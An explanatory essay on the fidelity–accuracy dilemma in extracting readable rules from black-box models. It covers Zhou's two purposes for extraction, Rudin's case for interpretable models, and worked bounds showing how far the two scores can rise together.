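# The fidelity–accuracy dilemma in extracting rules from black-box models

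## What rule extraction is and how the dilemma was identified

In machine learning, rule extraction means taking a trained model that predicts well but that nobody can read, and producing a simpler model from it that a person can follow line by line, usually a set of if-then rules or a decision tree. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when S. I. Gallant published a routine for turning a simple neural network into rules. Most later research also concerned neural networks, though many of the methods apply to other models.

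Two natural scores for the extracted rules are fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules give the same output as the original model, and accuracy is the share on which they give the correct output. If the original model were never wrong, the two scores would be equal. Real models make mistakes, and on each mistake the rules can copy the model or give the correct output, but not both. Zhou called this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma.

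### Black boxes and readable rules

In this literature, a black box is a trained model whose users cannot tell by inspecting it why it produced a given output. Neural networks are the standard example. Random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, are another.

A neural network is called a black box even though every number in it is open to view. It consists of units joined by weighted links. Each unit adds up the weighted signals that reach it and becomes active if the sum is high enough. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) explains why seeing the numbers doesn't help much. A typical network at the time had hundreds or thousands of them. The effect of one input often depends on the values of others, so the inputs can't be studied one at a time. The hidden units, which sit between input and output, rarely correspond to anything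 an expert would recognise, because a meaningful feature may be spread over many units and each unit plays a part in many features.

People put up with all this for the sake of accuracy. Craven compared neural networks with C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, on six prediction problems, and the networks did better on every one. In diagnosing heart disease, they were right on 84.5% of test cases, against 74.6% for the trees. He had picked the six problems because networks do well on them, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks in general. Extraction is worth the trouble in cases like these, but there is little reason to train a black box first where a readable model learned directly from the data predicts just as well.

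Craven illustrates extraction with a network small enough to check by hand. It has five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, whose links to a single output unit carry the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. An input counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the output is "yes" when the weighted sum exceeds 9. Three rules describe it:

```
if x1 and x2 and x3       then yes
if x1 and x2 and not x5   then yes
if x1 and x3 and not x5   then yes
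```

In every other case the output is "no". Under the second rule, x1 and x2 are on and bring the sum to 10, which is enough. Turning x5 on would lower the sum to 6, but the rule requires x5 to be off. The other two inputs can only raise the sum or leave it unchanged, so the rule holds whatever their values. Without "not x5", the rule would fail for some inputs.

These rules reproduce the network exactly on all 32 possible inputs, but exact extraction is rarely feasible for networks of realistic size. Each yes/no input can appear in a rule, appear negated or be absent, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ different rules of this form, or 243 for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Practical methods stop the search early and produce rules that only approximate the black box. Researchers use the term surrogate for any simpler model trained to imitate a black box, and these approximate rules are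 surrogates that people can read.

### Reading the weights or querying the model

Decompositional methods extract rules from a network one unit at a time. They find the conditions that activate each unit, write those conditions as rules, and then chain the rules together from the inputs to the output.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared two methods of this type. The older one, which they call SUBSET, looks for groups of a unit's incoming links whose combined weight is enough to activate the unit, whatever the other links carry. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of links, so they capped the number of rules per unit in their version, but it still returned about 300 rules on each of their two main problems.

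Their own method, MofN, builds on their observation that many of SUBSET's rules were variations on a single condition of the form "at least M of these N things are true". MofN clusters links of similar weight, gives every link in a cluster the cluster's average weight, and deletes clusters that don't affect whether the unit becomes active. It then retrains the units' thresholds to compensate for these changes, writes one rule per unit, and simplifies the rules where it can. In one of their worked examples, a unit has seven incoming links, four with weights averaging 1.1 and three averaging 6.1. The four weak links can never change whether the unit becomes active, so MofN deletes them and produces the rule "at least 2 of these 3".

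Both methods treat each unit as either fully on or fully off, which is only roughly true. Towell and Shavlik also acknowledge that the small weights a method discards can add up, so the rules will sometimes fire when the network would not, or fail to fire when it would. They see no way to limit the kinds of difference without copying the network.

Pedagogical methods do not examine the inside of the model. They send it an input, called a query, which may be a real or invented case, and record the output, called the black-box label. After enough queries, the task becomes an ordinary learning problem of finding rules that predict the black-box labels. Craven's algorithm TREPAN builds a decision tree this way. It generates queries that resemble the training data so that the tree follows the network most closely in the regions where cases occur. In his classification experiments, it required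 10,000 labelled inputs at a node before choosing a test or a final answer there.

Craven notes that weight-reading methods usually need less computation but apply to fewer models. A method that relies only on queries works on almost any model that returns an output. In one problem, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, he applied TREPAN to ensembles of twenty neural networks, using the networks' combined prediction as the output. Some methods, which Zhou lists as eclectic, mix the two approaches.

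### Four criteria for judging the rules

By the middle of the 1990s there were enough extraction methods to call for a common standard. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, supplied one, and Zhou describes it as still the prevailing framework nine years later. As he sets it out, it has four criteria:

- Fidelity is the percentage of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same classification.
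- Accuracy is the percentage of test cases that the rules classify correctly.
- Consistency holds if the rules extracted under different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way.
- Comprehensibility depends on how many rules there are and how many conditions each one contains.

Fidelity and accuracy differ only in what one compares the rules with. Fidelity uses the black-box label, while accuracy uses the true label, meaning the outcome recorded in the data. Craven measured both on cases held back from the extraction, because he wanted an unbiased estimate and wanted agreement to count most on the most common kinds of case.

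His results show that fidelity and accuracy can differ widely. On the heart-disease problem, TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 96.0% of test cases and were right on 83.2%, close to the networks' own 84.5%. On the telephone problem, the trees agreed with the ensembles on 89.3% of cases but were right on only 63.3%. This low accuracy does not indicate a great failure of extraction, since the ensembles were right on only 65.3%. But someone who saw only the fidelity figure might think the trees were much more accurate than they were.

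Nothing in the framework suggests that a researcher might have to choose between fidelity and accuracy. Copying a good network looks like a sensible way to get good rules, and Zhou writes that extraction should, in principle, pursue all four qualities.

### Rules that beat their own network

Some results had already cast doubt on this view. Zhou cites six papers, one of them his own, in which researchers observed that extracted rules may generalise better to new cases than the network they came from.

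One of the six is Towell and Shavlik's work on DNA. Unusually, they translated a rough set of textbook rules into a network, trained it on examples, and then extracted improved rules from it. On one task, finding the points where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of a DNA sequence, the MofN rules made fewer errors on test cases than the networks did, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a second task, recognising where gene expression starts, rules had done better than networks in earlier tests, but this advantage disappeared after Towell and Shavlik changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a model to learn accidents of its training examples.

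Towell and Shavlik concluded that extraction itself probably reduces overfitting, because MofN discards small weights, some of which reflect accidents of the training data. Their experiments on an artificial task, where the correct rules were known, support this. The task involved 432 made-up figures described by six features, and the networks started from deliberately corrupted versions of the correct rules. In twelve of the thirteen variants they plotted, the MofN rules classified the whole population correctly after fewer training examples than the network needed. Where the rules succeeded and the network did not, the network had been perfect on its training examples, but stray low-weight links caused errors on the rest. This is better evidence for their explanation than the DNA results, where the differences were small or disappeared.

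Towell and Shavlik also split their fidelity figures according to whether the network was right. On the training examples for the cutting-point task, MofN rules agreed with the network 95% of the time when the network was correct and 31% of the time when it was wrong. For the gene-start task, the figures were 98% and 10%. The overall agreement rates imply that the networks were wrong on only a few per cent of these examples, so the low figures are based on few cases. Still, the rules were far more likely to disagree with the network when it was wrong than when it was right. On the cutting-point task, most disagreements were on examples the network had right, because there were so many more of them. Every disagreement lowered the rules' fidelity score, whether or not it corrected a mistake. Towell and Shavlik reported this without treating it as a problem for the scoring.

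### Zhou's argument from a single case

The question became pressing for Zhou because of REFNE, a pedagogical method for ensembles of neural networks that he introduced with Jiang and Chen (2003). An ensemble often predicts better than one network but is even harder to understand because it combines several. REFNE uses the trained ensemble to generate labelled instances and then extracts rules from them.

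It can run in more than one configuration. With one, Zhou and colleagues obtained rules that followed the ensemble closely. With another, the rules predicted better than the ensemble itself. A year later Zhou summarised the results in a two-line table, which gives grades and no percentages:

| Configuration | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | moderate |
| 2 | moderate | high |

The 2003 paper had not addressed which configuration a user should prefer. The four criteria don't settle the question either, since each configuration performs best on one of them.

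To show that the trouble was not peculiar to REFNE, Zhou wrote the two scores as formulas. Let X be the test set, h(x) the correct output for a case x, f_N(x) the network's output and f_R(x) the output of the rules. Then:

```
fidelity = 1 − Prob{ x in X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x) }
accuracy = 1 − Prob{ x in X : f_R(x) ≠ h(x) }
```

Each formula subtracts a rate of disagreement from 1. A disputed case is a case t that the network gets wrong, so that f_N(t) ≠ h(t). If we add such a case to the test set and are free to adjust the rules for it, making them give the network's answer lowers accuracy, while making them give the correct answer lowers fidelity.

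Suppose the rules agree with the network on 90 of 100 test cases and are correct on 85. Adding the disputed case brings the total to 101. If the rules repeat the network's mistake, their fidelity is 90.1% and their accuracy is 84.2%. If they give the correct answer, their fidelity is 89.1% and their accuracy is 85.1%. When there are more than two possible answers, the rules could also give an incorrect answer that differs from the network's, which would lower both scores.

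The argument needs no experiment and applies to any black box and any extraction method, but it concerns only the cases the network gets wrong. Where the network is right, correcting a wrong answer from the rules improves both fidelity and accuracy. How far both can improve in this way depends on how often the black box errs and how good the rules already are. Zhou suitably limits his claim, saying that high fidelity and high accuracy together may be impossible in certain situations, and that improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

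Zhou's argument explains how extracted rules can be more accurate than the network they came from. An extraction algorithm may implicitly detect a mistake by the network while building the rules. It must then either reproduce the mistake, which lowers accuracy, or depart from the network, which lowers fidelity. Rules that predict better than their network must therefore disagree with it on some cases, and raising their fidelity to 100% would reduce their accuracy to the network's level. Zhou points out that several research groups had nonetheless aimed for perfect or arbitrarily high fidelity, or claimed to have reached it.

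He does not explain why the conflict is severe for some networks and mild for others. In a footnote, he guesses that it depends on the number of training examples, the complexity of the task and the complexity of the network, but he leaves the investigation to future work. He instead criticizes the scoring framework, arguing that it conflates two different purposes for extracting rules and that neither purpose requires both scores.

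## Deciding whether the rules will replace the black box or explain it

To avoid the dilemma, Zhou proposes deciding whether the rules will replace the black box or explain it, then dropping the score that is irrelevant to that purpose.

### Two purposes and two sets of criteria

Zhou considers the main purpose of rule extraction to be getting a model that predicts well and that people can read. He calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks. The network is only a tool, so the rules don't have to resemble it. Zhou therefore drops fidelity and keeps accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility (ACC). This also settles the open choice between the REFNE configurations, because the one with the more accurate rules is now better.

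The second purpose is rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims to understand how the trained network works. For this purpose, Zhou drops accuracy from the criteria and keeps fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility (FCC). He sees no reason to care whether the rules predict well if they reproduce the network faithfully.

For this second purpose, he even considers it a flaw if the rules are more accurate than the network, because such rules can't show how the network works. Suppose a network is wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and the rules give the correct answer on six of those ten and copy the network everywhere else. The rules have 94% fidelity and 96% accuracy, compared with the network's 90% accuracy. Someone who studies the rules to find the network's mistakes will miss six of the ten.

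Now suppose that a second set of rules copies all ten mistakes but gives wrong answers on six cases that the network got right. Its fidelity is also 94%, but its accuracy is only 84%, so accuracy distinguishes the two sets when fidelity can't. Accuracy is therefore useful for judging an explanation unless fidelity is perfect or nearly so. Comparing the rules' accuracy with the network's helps to show whether the rules leave out the network's mistakes or add new ones.

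Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees with Zhou that there is no coherent halfway point between replacing the black box and explaining it.

### Four uses

A lender that replaces its old credit model with rules can choose among equally readable sets of rules by accuracy, meaning how well they separate borrowers who repay from borrowers who default. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) compared four methods that extract short lists of rules from random forests. On a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, with at most four rules per list, three of the methods were right on 67% to 71% of test cases and the fourth on 52%.

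During the changeover, fidelity is still useful because it shows how many applicants would get a different decision, but it doesn't show which decisions are better. A lender usually learns about repayment only from the people it approved, so if the rules would accept someone the old model turned down, the lender may have no record to check that decision against.

**An auditor looking for a model's errors** needs fidelity, above all on the disputed cases. Overall fidelity can be high even when fidelity on those cases is low, as with Towell and Shavlik's MofN rules, which mostly disagreed with the network where it was wrong. Those rules might suit someone who wanted to replace the network, but an auditor using them would miss most of the network's errors.

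In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited all 32 by querying them. For each model, it wrote a list of problems and a surrogate, which was a formula rather than a set of rules. Liu and Yang scored the surrogates only on how well they reproduced the models' outputs, not on how well they predicted patient outcomes. The average R² was 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect match. The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

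One of the planted flaws reversed the effect of age, so the model gave older patients a lower risk of death. A surrogate that corrected this would probably have predicted deaths better, but it would have hidden the flaw. This is a practical example of Zhou's objection to overly accurate rules. Fidelity alone isn't enough for an auditor, who needs medical knowledge or true outcomes to recognise that the reversed effect is an error. Some auditors might also compare the surrogate with a second model fitted to the outcomes.

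The test was easier than most real audits because the flaws were large and the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for. A script written to find the flaws found all 24.

Using a model to learn about the data fits neither of Zhou's purposes well. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon behind its data, and a scientist usually wants the second. Oh's example is a study of pancreatic tissue in type 2 diabetes. In the best model, attention was highest for nerve structures and two other cell types, not for the beta cells on which diabetes research has concentrated. Explanations of the models also pointed to fat cells close to the islets, the clusters that contain beta cells. The researchers then measured the distance between the fat cells and the islets and tested it statistically, allowing for age,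 sex and body mass.

The separate test is essential because a faithful account of a model includes whatever noise the model has learned. Liu and Yang collected 601 relationships from their eight unflawed stroke models, leaving out any already on a list of established risk factors. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Checking the relationships against the training data beforehand raised the figure to 33%, but candidates from an ordinary regression did about as well after the same check, at 30%.

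High fidelity doesn't guarantee that a surrogate has captured what the black box has learned about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, but against the true costs its R² was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data. The surrogate had missed the part of the network that made it better than a linear model. This result comes from a single real dataset and a linear surrogate, but the same thing could happen with rules. A scientist should therefore judge the rules on new data and use fidelity only to check whether a finding came from the model.

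When a hospital shows rules beside a model's output, it is keeping the model and explaining it, so fidelity matters most. High average fidelity isn't enough, because a doctor sees one patient at a time. For each patient, the software can compare the rule's output with the model's, without needing a true label, and withhold the rule when they differ. Accuracy also matters, because if the rules are right more often than the model when the two disagree, the hospital should reconsider keeping the model.

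| Use | Measure that decides | What the other measure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lender replacing a scoring model | Accuracy | Fidelity: how many decisions will change |
| Auditor looking for errors | Fidelity, especially on disputed cases | Accuracy: whether the rules may be hiding errors |
| Scientist learning about the data | Accuracy on new data, with a test of each relationship | Fidelity: whether a finding came from the model |
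| Hospital showing rules beside an output | Fidelity on the case in hand | Accuracy: whether the model is worth keeping |

Zhou is right that rules should be chosen by a single measure, either fidelity or accuracy, in each of these uses, and a blend of the two would serve none of them. But he goes too far in treating the other measure as irrelevant.

### Rudin's argument for starting with a readable model

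The hospital example assumes that an imperfect explanation is better than none. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) disagrees for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, as in medicine and criminal justice.

Rudin starts by claiming that explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. Any explanation they need alongside a black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and if users can't tell when, she says, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

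Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Craven's three rules matched their small network on every possible input, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes surrogate methods that require identical outputs across the whole domain of interest. But these cases don't weaken her main point, since a readable model that always gives the same output makes the black box unnecessary. The 90% example is weaker, because users who have both outputs can see whether the two agree on a given case.

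They can't see whether the rules and the model reached the same output for the same reasons, which is Rudin's more serious objection. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. A surrogate could therefore use race to reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't use it. Fidelity as Zhou defines it compares only outputs, so it can't detect this difference.

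She also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. On data from one Florida county, a rule list learned directly from the data had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. The whole list is:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male                then predict arrest
else if age is 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences    then predict arrest
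else if more than 3 prior offences             then predict arrest
else                                           predict no arrest
```

Rudin concludes that modelers should start with an interpretable model when the stakes are high. Such a model is its own explanation, so it doesn't have to be faithful to a second model, and the fidelity–accuracy dilemma doesn't arise.

### Replies to Rudin

Some philosophers of science argue that a false explanation isn't necessarily bad. *SIDEs* (2024) points out that scientists routinely distort the truth on purpose. The ideal gas law is false of every real gas but still useful. By contrast, a simplification in a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution unfairly shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the modellers had to remove it. Both are inaccurate, so inaccuracy alone can't explain why only one is acceptable. Similarly, Oh accepts approximate explanations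 if researchers state their limits and test what follows from them.

This is a good reply for scientists, who can test a hypothesis before anyone relies on it, but it is less convincing for a defendant or a patient, whose case may be decided before any such test. Oh restricts his defence to scientific uses and open models, and admits he has no measurable standard for how closely an explanation must be bounded.

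A more practical reply is that the person who needs the explanation often can't replace the model. It may belong to a company that sells only its predictions, or it may have already produced the disputed decision. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives the example of legal proceedings, where someone may have to explain a model after the fact. Building a readable model instead wouldn't help an auditor in that position, whose task is to examine the existing one.

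Rudin accepts that ownership is a major obstacle and sees policy as the only way around it. She proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems easier to defend, since it would give buyers the comparison they need without making a regulator decide which models count as readable. Neither proposal helps someone who has to explain a decision a black box has already made.

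The remaining reply is that perhaps no readable model can match the black box. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) notes that readable models may not be expressive enough for complex tasks. Rudin grants that such cases could exist but says she has never met one in high-stakes work. Much of her evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features, and she acknowledges that good readable models can take a lot of computation and expert time to build. She also warns against unfair comparisons, such as setting a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 against a modern neural network. A milder form of this complaint applies to Craven's comparison with C4.5. The networks beat the trees that C4.5 grew, but that doesn't show they would have beaten the best possible readable model.

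### Fitting rules directly to the data first

Nobody can settle this last disagreement in general, but one can usually settle it for a particular problem. Before extracting anything, one should fit rules directly to the true labels, using the same training data and size limit, and compare them with the black box on the same test cases. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model.

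The results vary widely, but the stroke models of Liu and Yang support Rudin. For each of two bad outcomes, Liu and Yang measured how often a model gave a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Logistic regression, the simplest of their four kinds of model, scored 0.794 on both outcomes. The neural networks scored 0.791 and 0.789, and the boosted trees scored 0.792 on both. A hospital picking one of these models would gain no accuracy by choosing a black box.

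In a demonstration of a tool for querying explanations, *ReasonX* (2026) compares a black box with a decision tree three levels deep, fitted directly to the data. The tree was right on 80.2% of cases, and the black box, XGBoost, which combines many trees, was right on 85.1%. A surrogate tree of the same depth agreed with XGBoost on 92.1% of held-out cases. This fidelity score doesn't establish that the surrogate is more accurate than the directly fitted tree, because on the other 7.9% of cases the surrogate may have corrected XGBoost's mistakes or added its own. Someone who wants to replace XGBoost with the surrogate would also have to measure the surrogate's accuracy.

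If the aim is to replace the black box, extraction is unnecessary when the directly fitted rules are about as accurate as the black box. If the black box is clearly more accurate, extraction is worth trying, but the extra step is justified only if the extracted rules are better than the directly fitted ones. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate would not meet this requirement.

If the aim is to explain the black box, the baseline's fidelity is also worth measuring, because it shows how much agreement rules can reach without using the black box. Directly fitted rules will agree with a good black box on many cases simply because both are often right. Extracted rules with no higher fidelity probably reveal little that is specific to the model.

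### Whether researchers now state their purpose

Recent papers differ in how well their evaluation matches their purpose. Bonasera and Carrizosa cite Zhou's distinction and observe that earlier work on extracting rules from tree ensembles compared methods on prediction and neglected fidelity. But their own purpose isn't entirely clear, because they describe their result both as a condensed model that keeps most of the forest's predictive power and as an explanation of the forest. They suggest that the forest could still supply the prediction when no rule covers a new case, which assumes that the user has kept the forest.

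Bonasera and Carrizosa report both accuracy and fidelity. Across 14 classification datasets, their rules and those of another method, SIRUS, were both right on 80% of test cases on average, but SIRUS disagreed with the forest on 5.4% of cases and their method on 10.7%. The two methods are therefore equally accurate for someone who wants to replace the forest, while SIRUS is clearly better for someone who wants to explain it, if fidelity is defined as Zhou defines it. Bonasera and Carrizosa's method does better on two measures they devised for how well the rules represent the forest's internal structure, which is close to Rudin's concern about matching outputs for the wrong reasons. They say that the choice of method depends on the desired result, but they frame it as a choice between many short rules and fewer, more representative ones.

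*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) has a clearer aim, to find simple rules that describe how certain neural networks make predictions from tables of data. A rule must follow the network's graded outputs, agree with its final answers case by case, and still match it after an intervention that preserves only the components named in the rule. Its accuracy must also be within three percentage points of the network's. Zhou would have dropped this last condition, but here it helps test the explanation by excluding rules that match the network on average but fail on hard examples. The case-by-case condition excludes rules that reach similar accuracy by getting different examples right.

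Liu and Yang separate the purposes most fully. They test whether the language model can describe what a black box computes, by checking the descriptions against the black box; whether it can find the faults, by planting flaws; and whether the unexpected patterns are real, by looking at outcomes in later patients. The same audits did very well on the first two tests and poorly on the third, a difference that one combined score would have hidden.

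## How far fidelity and accuracy can rise together

Someone who has decided which measure matters more still needs to know how much of the other they must give up. Counting cases gives part of the answer. The black box's accuracy limits the sum of the rules' fidelity and accuracy, and the rules' fidelity confines their accuracy to a range. Where that accuracy falls within the range depends on which cases the rules and the black box disagree about.

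### Two limits from counting cases

Zhou used a single disputed case to show that the two scores can conflict. To see how large the conflict can get, give the rules one point for every case on which they match the true label and one for every case on which they match the black-box label. Where the black box is right, the two labels are the same and the rules can earn both points. Where it is wrong, they can earn only one. If a is the black box's accuracy, the best average total is therefore 2a + (1 − a), which gives the first limit:

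```
accuracy + fidelity ≤ 1 + a
```

If a black box is right on 90% of cases, the fidelity and accuracy of the extracted rules can add up to at most 1.90. Rules reach this maximum if they copy the black box perfectly (fidelity 1.00, accuracy 0.90) or if they are always right (fidelity 0.90, accuracy 1.00).

The second limit starts from the fact that the rules and the black box are right on exactly the same cases wherever they agree. Their accuracies can differ only through the disagreements. If d is the share of cases on which they disagree, so that d = 1 − fidelity, then:

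```
a − d ≤ accuracy ≤ a + d
```

The upper half of this range restates the first limit. The lower half adds a guarantee that rules with high fidelity to a good black box can't be much less accurate than the black box. When d is zero, the range shrinks to a single point. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that converts a neural network into a complete list of rules. The full list agrees with the network on every input, so its test accuracy is the same. A shorter version keeps only some of the rules, which makes it easier to read but slightly less accurate than the network.

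Under this guarantee, the fidelity score in the *ReasonX* demonstration could not show whether the surrogate tree was more accurate than the tree fitted directly to the data. The black box was right on 85.1% of cases, and the surrogate agreed with it on 92.1%. If both figures refer to the same cases, the surrogate's accuracy could be anything from 77.2% to 93.0%, a range that includes the direct tree's 80.2%. For fidelity alone to prove the surrogate more accurate, d, the rate of disagreement, would have to be smaller than the black box's 4.9-percentage-point lead over the direct tree, which requires a fidelity above 95.1%.

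A further limit applies when the rules disagree with the black box more often than the black box is wrong, because the rules must then be wrong on some cases the black box got right. The truth, the black box and the rules are three ways of labelling the same cases, and the argument behind the first limit holds with any of the three in the black box's place. So the rules' accuracy plus a can't exceed 1 plus fidelity. With a = 0.90 and a fidelity of 0.85, accuracy can't exceed 0.95, although the range above seems to allow 1.

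### Where the disagreements fall

When there are only two possible answers, one more quantity fixes the rules' accuracy exactly. Let u be the share of all cases on which the black box is wrong and the rules disagree with it. With two answers, disagreeing with a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the rules gain u. On the remaining disagreements, d − u, the black box was right and the rules are wrong. Adding the gain and subtracting the loss gives:

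```
accuracy = a − (d − u) + u = a − d + 2u
```

Take a = 0.90 and a fidelity of 0.92. Out of every 100 cases, the rules and the black box disagree on eight, and the accuracy depends on how many of the eight are mistakes by the black box:

| Disagreements that fall on black-box errors, per 100 cases | Rules' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 (what chance would give) | 0.836 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.98 |

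Rules with the same fidelity score can nearly double the black box's error rate or remove four-fifths of it. To be more accurate than the black box, the rules must have more than half of their disagreements with it on cases it gets wrong. Those are only a tenth of all cases, so disagreements must fall on them more than five times as often as they would by chance. This becomes harder as the black box gets more accurate. It is also harder with three or more possible answers, because the rules can replace one wrong answer with another, and the formula then gives only an upper limit on their accuracy.

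Craven's heart-disease trees were decent extractions, agreeing with their networks on 96.0% of test cases, but they were slightly less accurate, at 83.2% against 84.5%. If the only possible answers are disease and no disease, the trees corrected the networks on about 1.35% of cases (u in the formula). That is about a third of the disagreements, roughly twice what chance would give, but the trees would have needed to correct more than half to be more accurate than the networks.

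Extracted rules may be no more accurate than the network even if they disagree with it far more often when it is wrong than when it is right. On the gene-start task, Towell and Shavlik's MofN rules disagreed with the network on 2% of the training examples it had right and on 90% of those it had wrong. At these rates, the rules are more accurate only if the network is wrong on more than about 2.2% of examples, because otherwise they introduce at least as many errors as they correct.

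### Raising both scores at once

The two-answer formula also shows how far the rules can improve before fidelity and accuracy conflict. The rules' combined score falls short of the limit of 1 + a by 2(d − u), twice the share of cases in which they disagree with the black box when it is right. Correcting any of these cases raises both accuracy and fidelity.

In the heart-disease example, the trees' fidelity and accuracy add up to 1.792, and the limit is 1.845. The gap of 0.053 means the trees were wrong on about 2.65% of cases where the network was right. Correcting all of these errors would have raised fidelity from 96.0% to about 98.7% and accuracy from 83.2% to about 85.9%, slightly above the network's. Beyond that point, raising one score would have lowered the other. This calculation needs the true labels and the black-box labels for the same cases, which are often easy to get for a test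 set.

Someone who compares extraction methods can therefore see fidelity and accuracy rise together and wrongly conclude that they don't conflict. *RECAST* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing a model from a small number of queries. In tests on two standard datasets, with 100 or 150 queries, its surrogates had the highest fidelity of the three methods compared and were competitive on accuracy. The paper concludes that closer agreement with the model did not reduce accuracy. That is a fair reading of those tests, but a surrogate built from so few queries probably still makes many ordinary mistakes, and fixing them raises both scores. The results are therefore weak evidence about what happens near the limit of how far both scores can rise together.

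*RECAST* also points out that fidelity and accuracy "need not correlate", because a surrogate can copy a model's systematic errors. This is right at moderate fidelity, where a wide range of accuracies is possible. But at very high fidelity, the rules' accuracy has to be close to the black box's, whatever errors the black box makes.

### When the form of the rules forces a choice

The limits described so far apply to any rules. Readable rules are also short, which can turn a mild conflict between fidelity and accuracy into a choice between two extremes.

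Suppose each case has two yes/no inputs, x1 and x2, which usually agree. The true label is x1, but the black box has learned to use x2:

| x1, x2 | Share of cases | True label | Black-box label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The black box is right in 80% of cases. If a rule may test only one input, the two sensible candidates are "x2", with a fidelity of 1 and an accuracy of 0.8, and "x1", with a fidelity of 0.8 and an accuracy of 1. For both rules, fidelity and accuracy add up to the limit of 1.8, and no single-input rule lies between them. Someone replacing the model needs "x1", but an auditor needs "x2" because it shows that the model relies on the wrong input.

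Longer rules make a compromise possible. The rule "x1 and x2" is right on one kind of disputed case and copies the black box on the other, so it scores 0.9 on both fidelity and accuracy, and the total is still 1.8. The rule also describes both the truth and the black box poorly, which gives some support to Zhou's view that a compromise serves nobody.

Restricting rules to a short form can force the same choice between fidelity and accuracy even when their total is well below the limit. Suppose we add a third input, x3, which is 1 on 70% of cases and independent of the other two. The truth is "x1 and x3", and the black box computes "x2 and x3", which makes it right on 86% of cases. Among rules that test one input, "x1" is the most accurate, with an accuracy of 0.85 and a fidelity of 0.71, while "x2" has an accuracy of 0.71 and a fidelity of 0.85. Each rule's scores total 1.56, far below the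 limit of 1.86, yet neither rule can be exchanged for another one-input rule that improves one score without lowering the other. Adding a second condition raises both scores: "x1 and x3" has an accuracy of 1 and a fidelity of 0.86, which is higher than even the fidelity of "x2". Part of the apparent conflict between fidelity and accuracy can therefore come from the limit on rule length.

### Random noise and systematic errors

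In a disputed case, either the black box made a mistake that it would repeat on similar cases, or the recorded outcome was an accident that no model could have predicted from the inputs. Rules can gain accuracy only by correcting the repeatable mistakes.

Let p be the probability that the black box's answer is right for cases that share the same inputs. With two possible answers, rules that disagree with the black box on these cases are right with probability 1 − p, so disagreeing improves accuracy only if p is below one half. The best possible predictor always gives the more likely answer, so its p is never below one half. No rules that use the same inputs can therefore beat it, however many cases in the test set they disagree on.

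Suppose that a clerk records 10% of labels wrongly, at random, and the black box has learned the true pattern perfectly. Measured against the records, the black box is right on 90% of cases. On each of the other cases in the test set, the rules do face Zhou's dilemma, because they can't match both the black box and the record. But a rule that matches the clerk's error on one of these cases will, on average, be wrong on nine out of ten later cases with the same inputs. If the rules disagree with the black box on a share d of cases, their expected accuracy in this example is 0.9 − 0.8d, so the most faithful rules are also the most accurate.

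This simple relation depends on the noise being equal everywhere. If some cases are close to a coin toss, a wrong answer on one of them lowers accuracy only slightly but lowers fidelity as much as a wrong answer on any other case. Suppose one set of rules disagrees with the best possible predictor on 5% of cases, where its p is 0.9, and another disagrees on 10%, where its p is 0.55. The first loses four percentage points of accuracy and the second loses one, so the second is more accurate but less faithful. A limited rule form can therefore still make the ranking by accuracy differ from the ranking by fidelity, although neither set of rules beats the black box.

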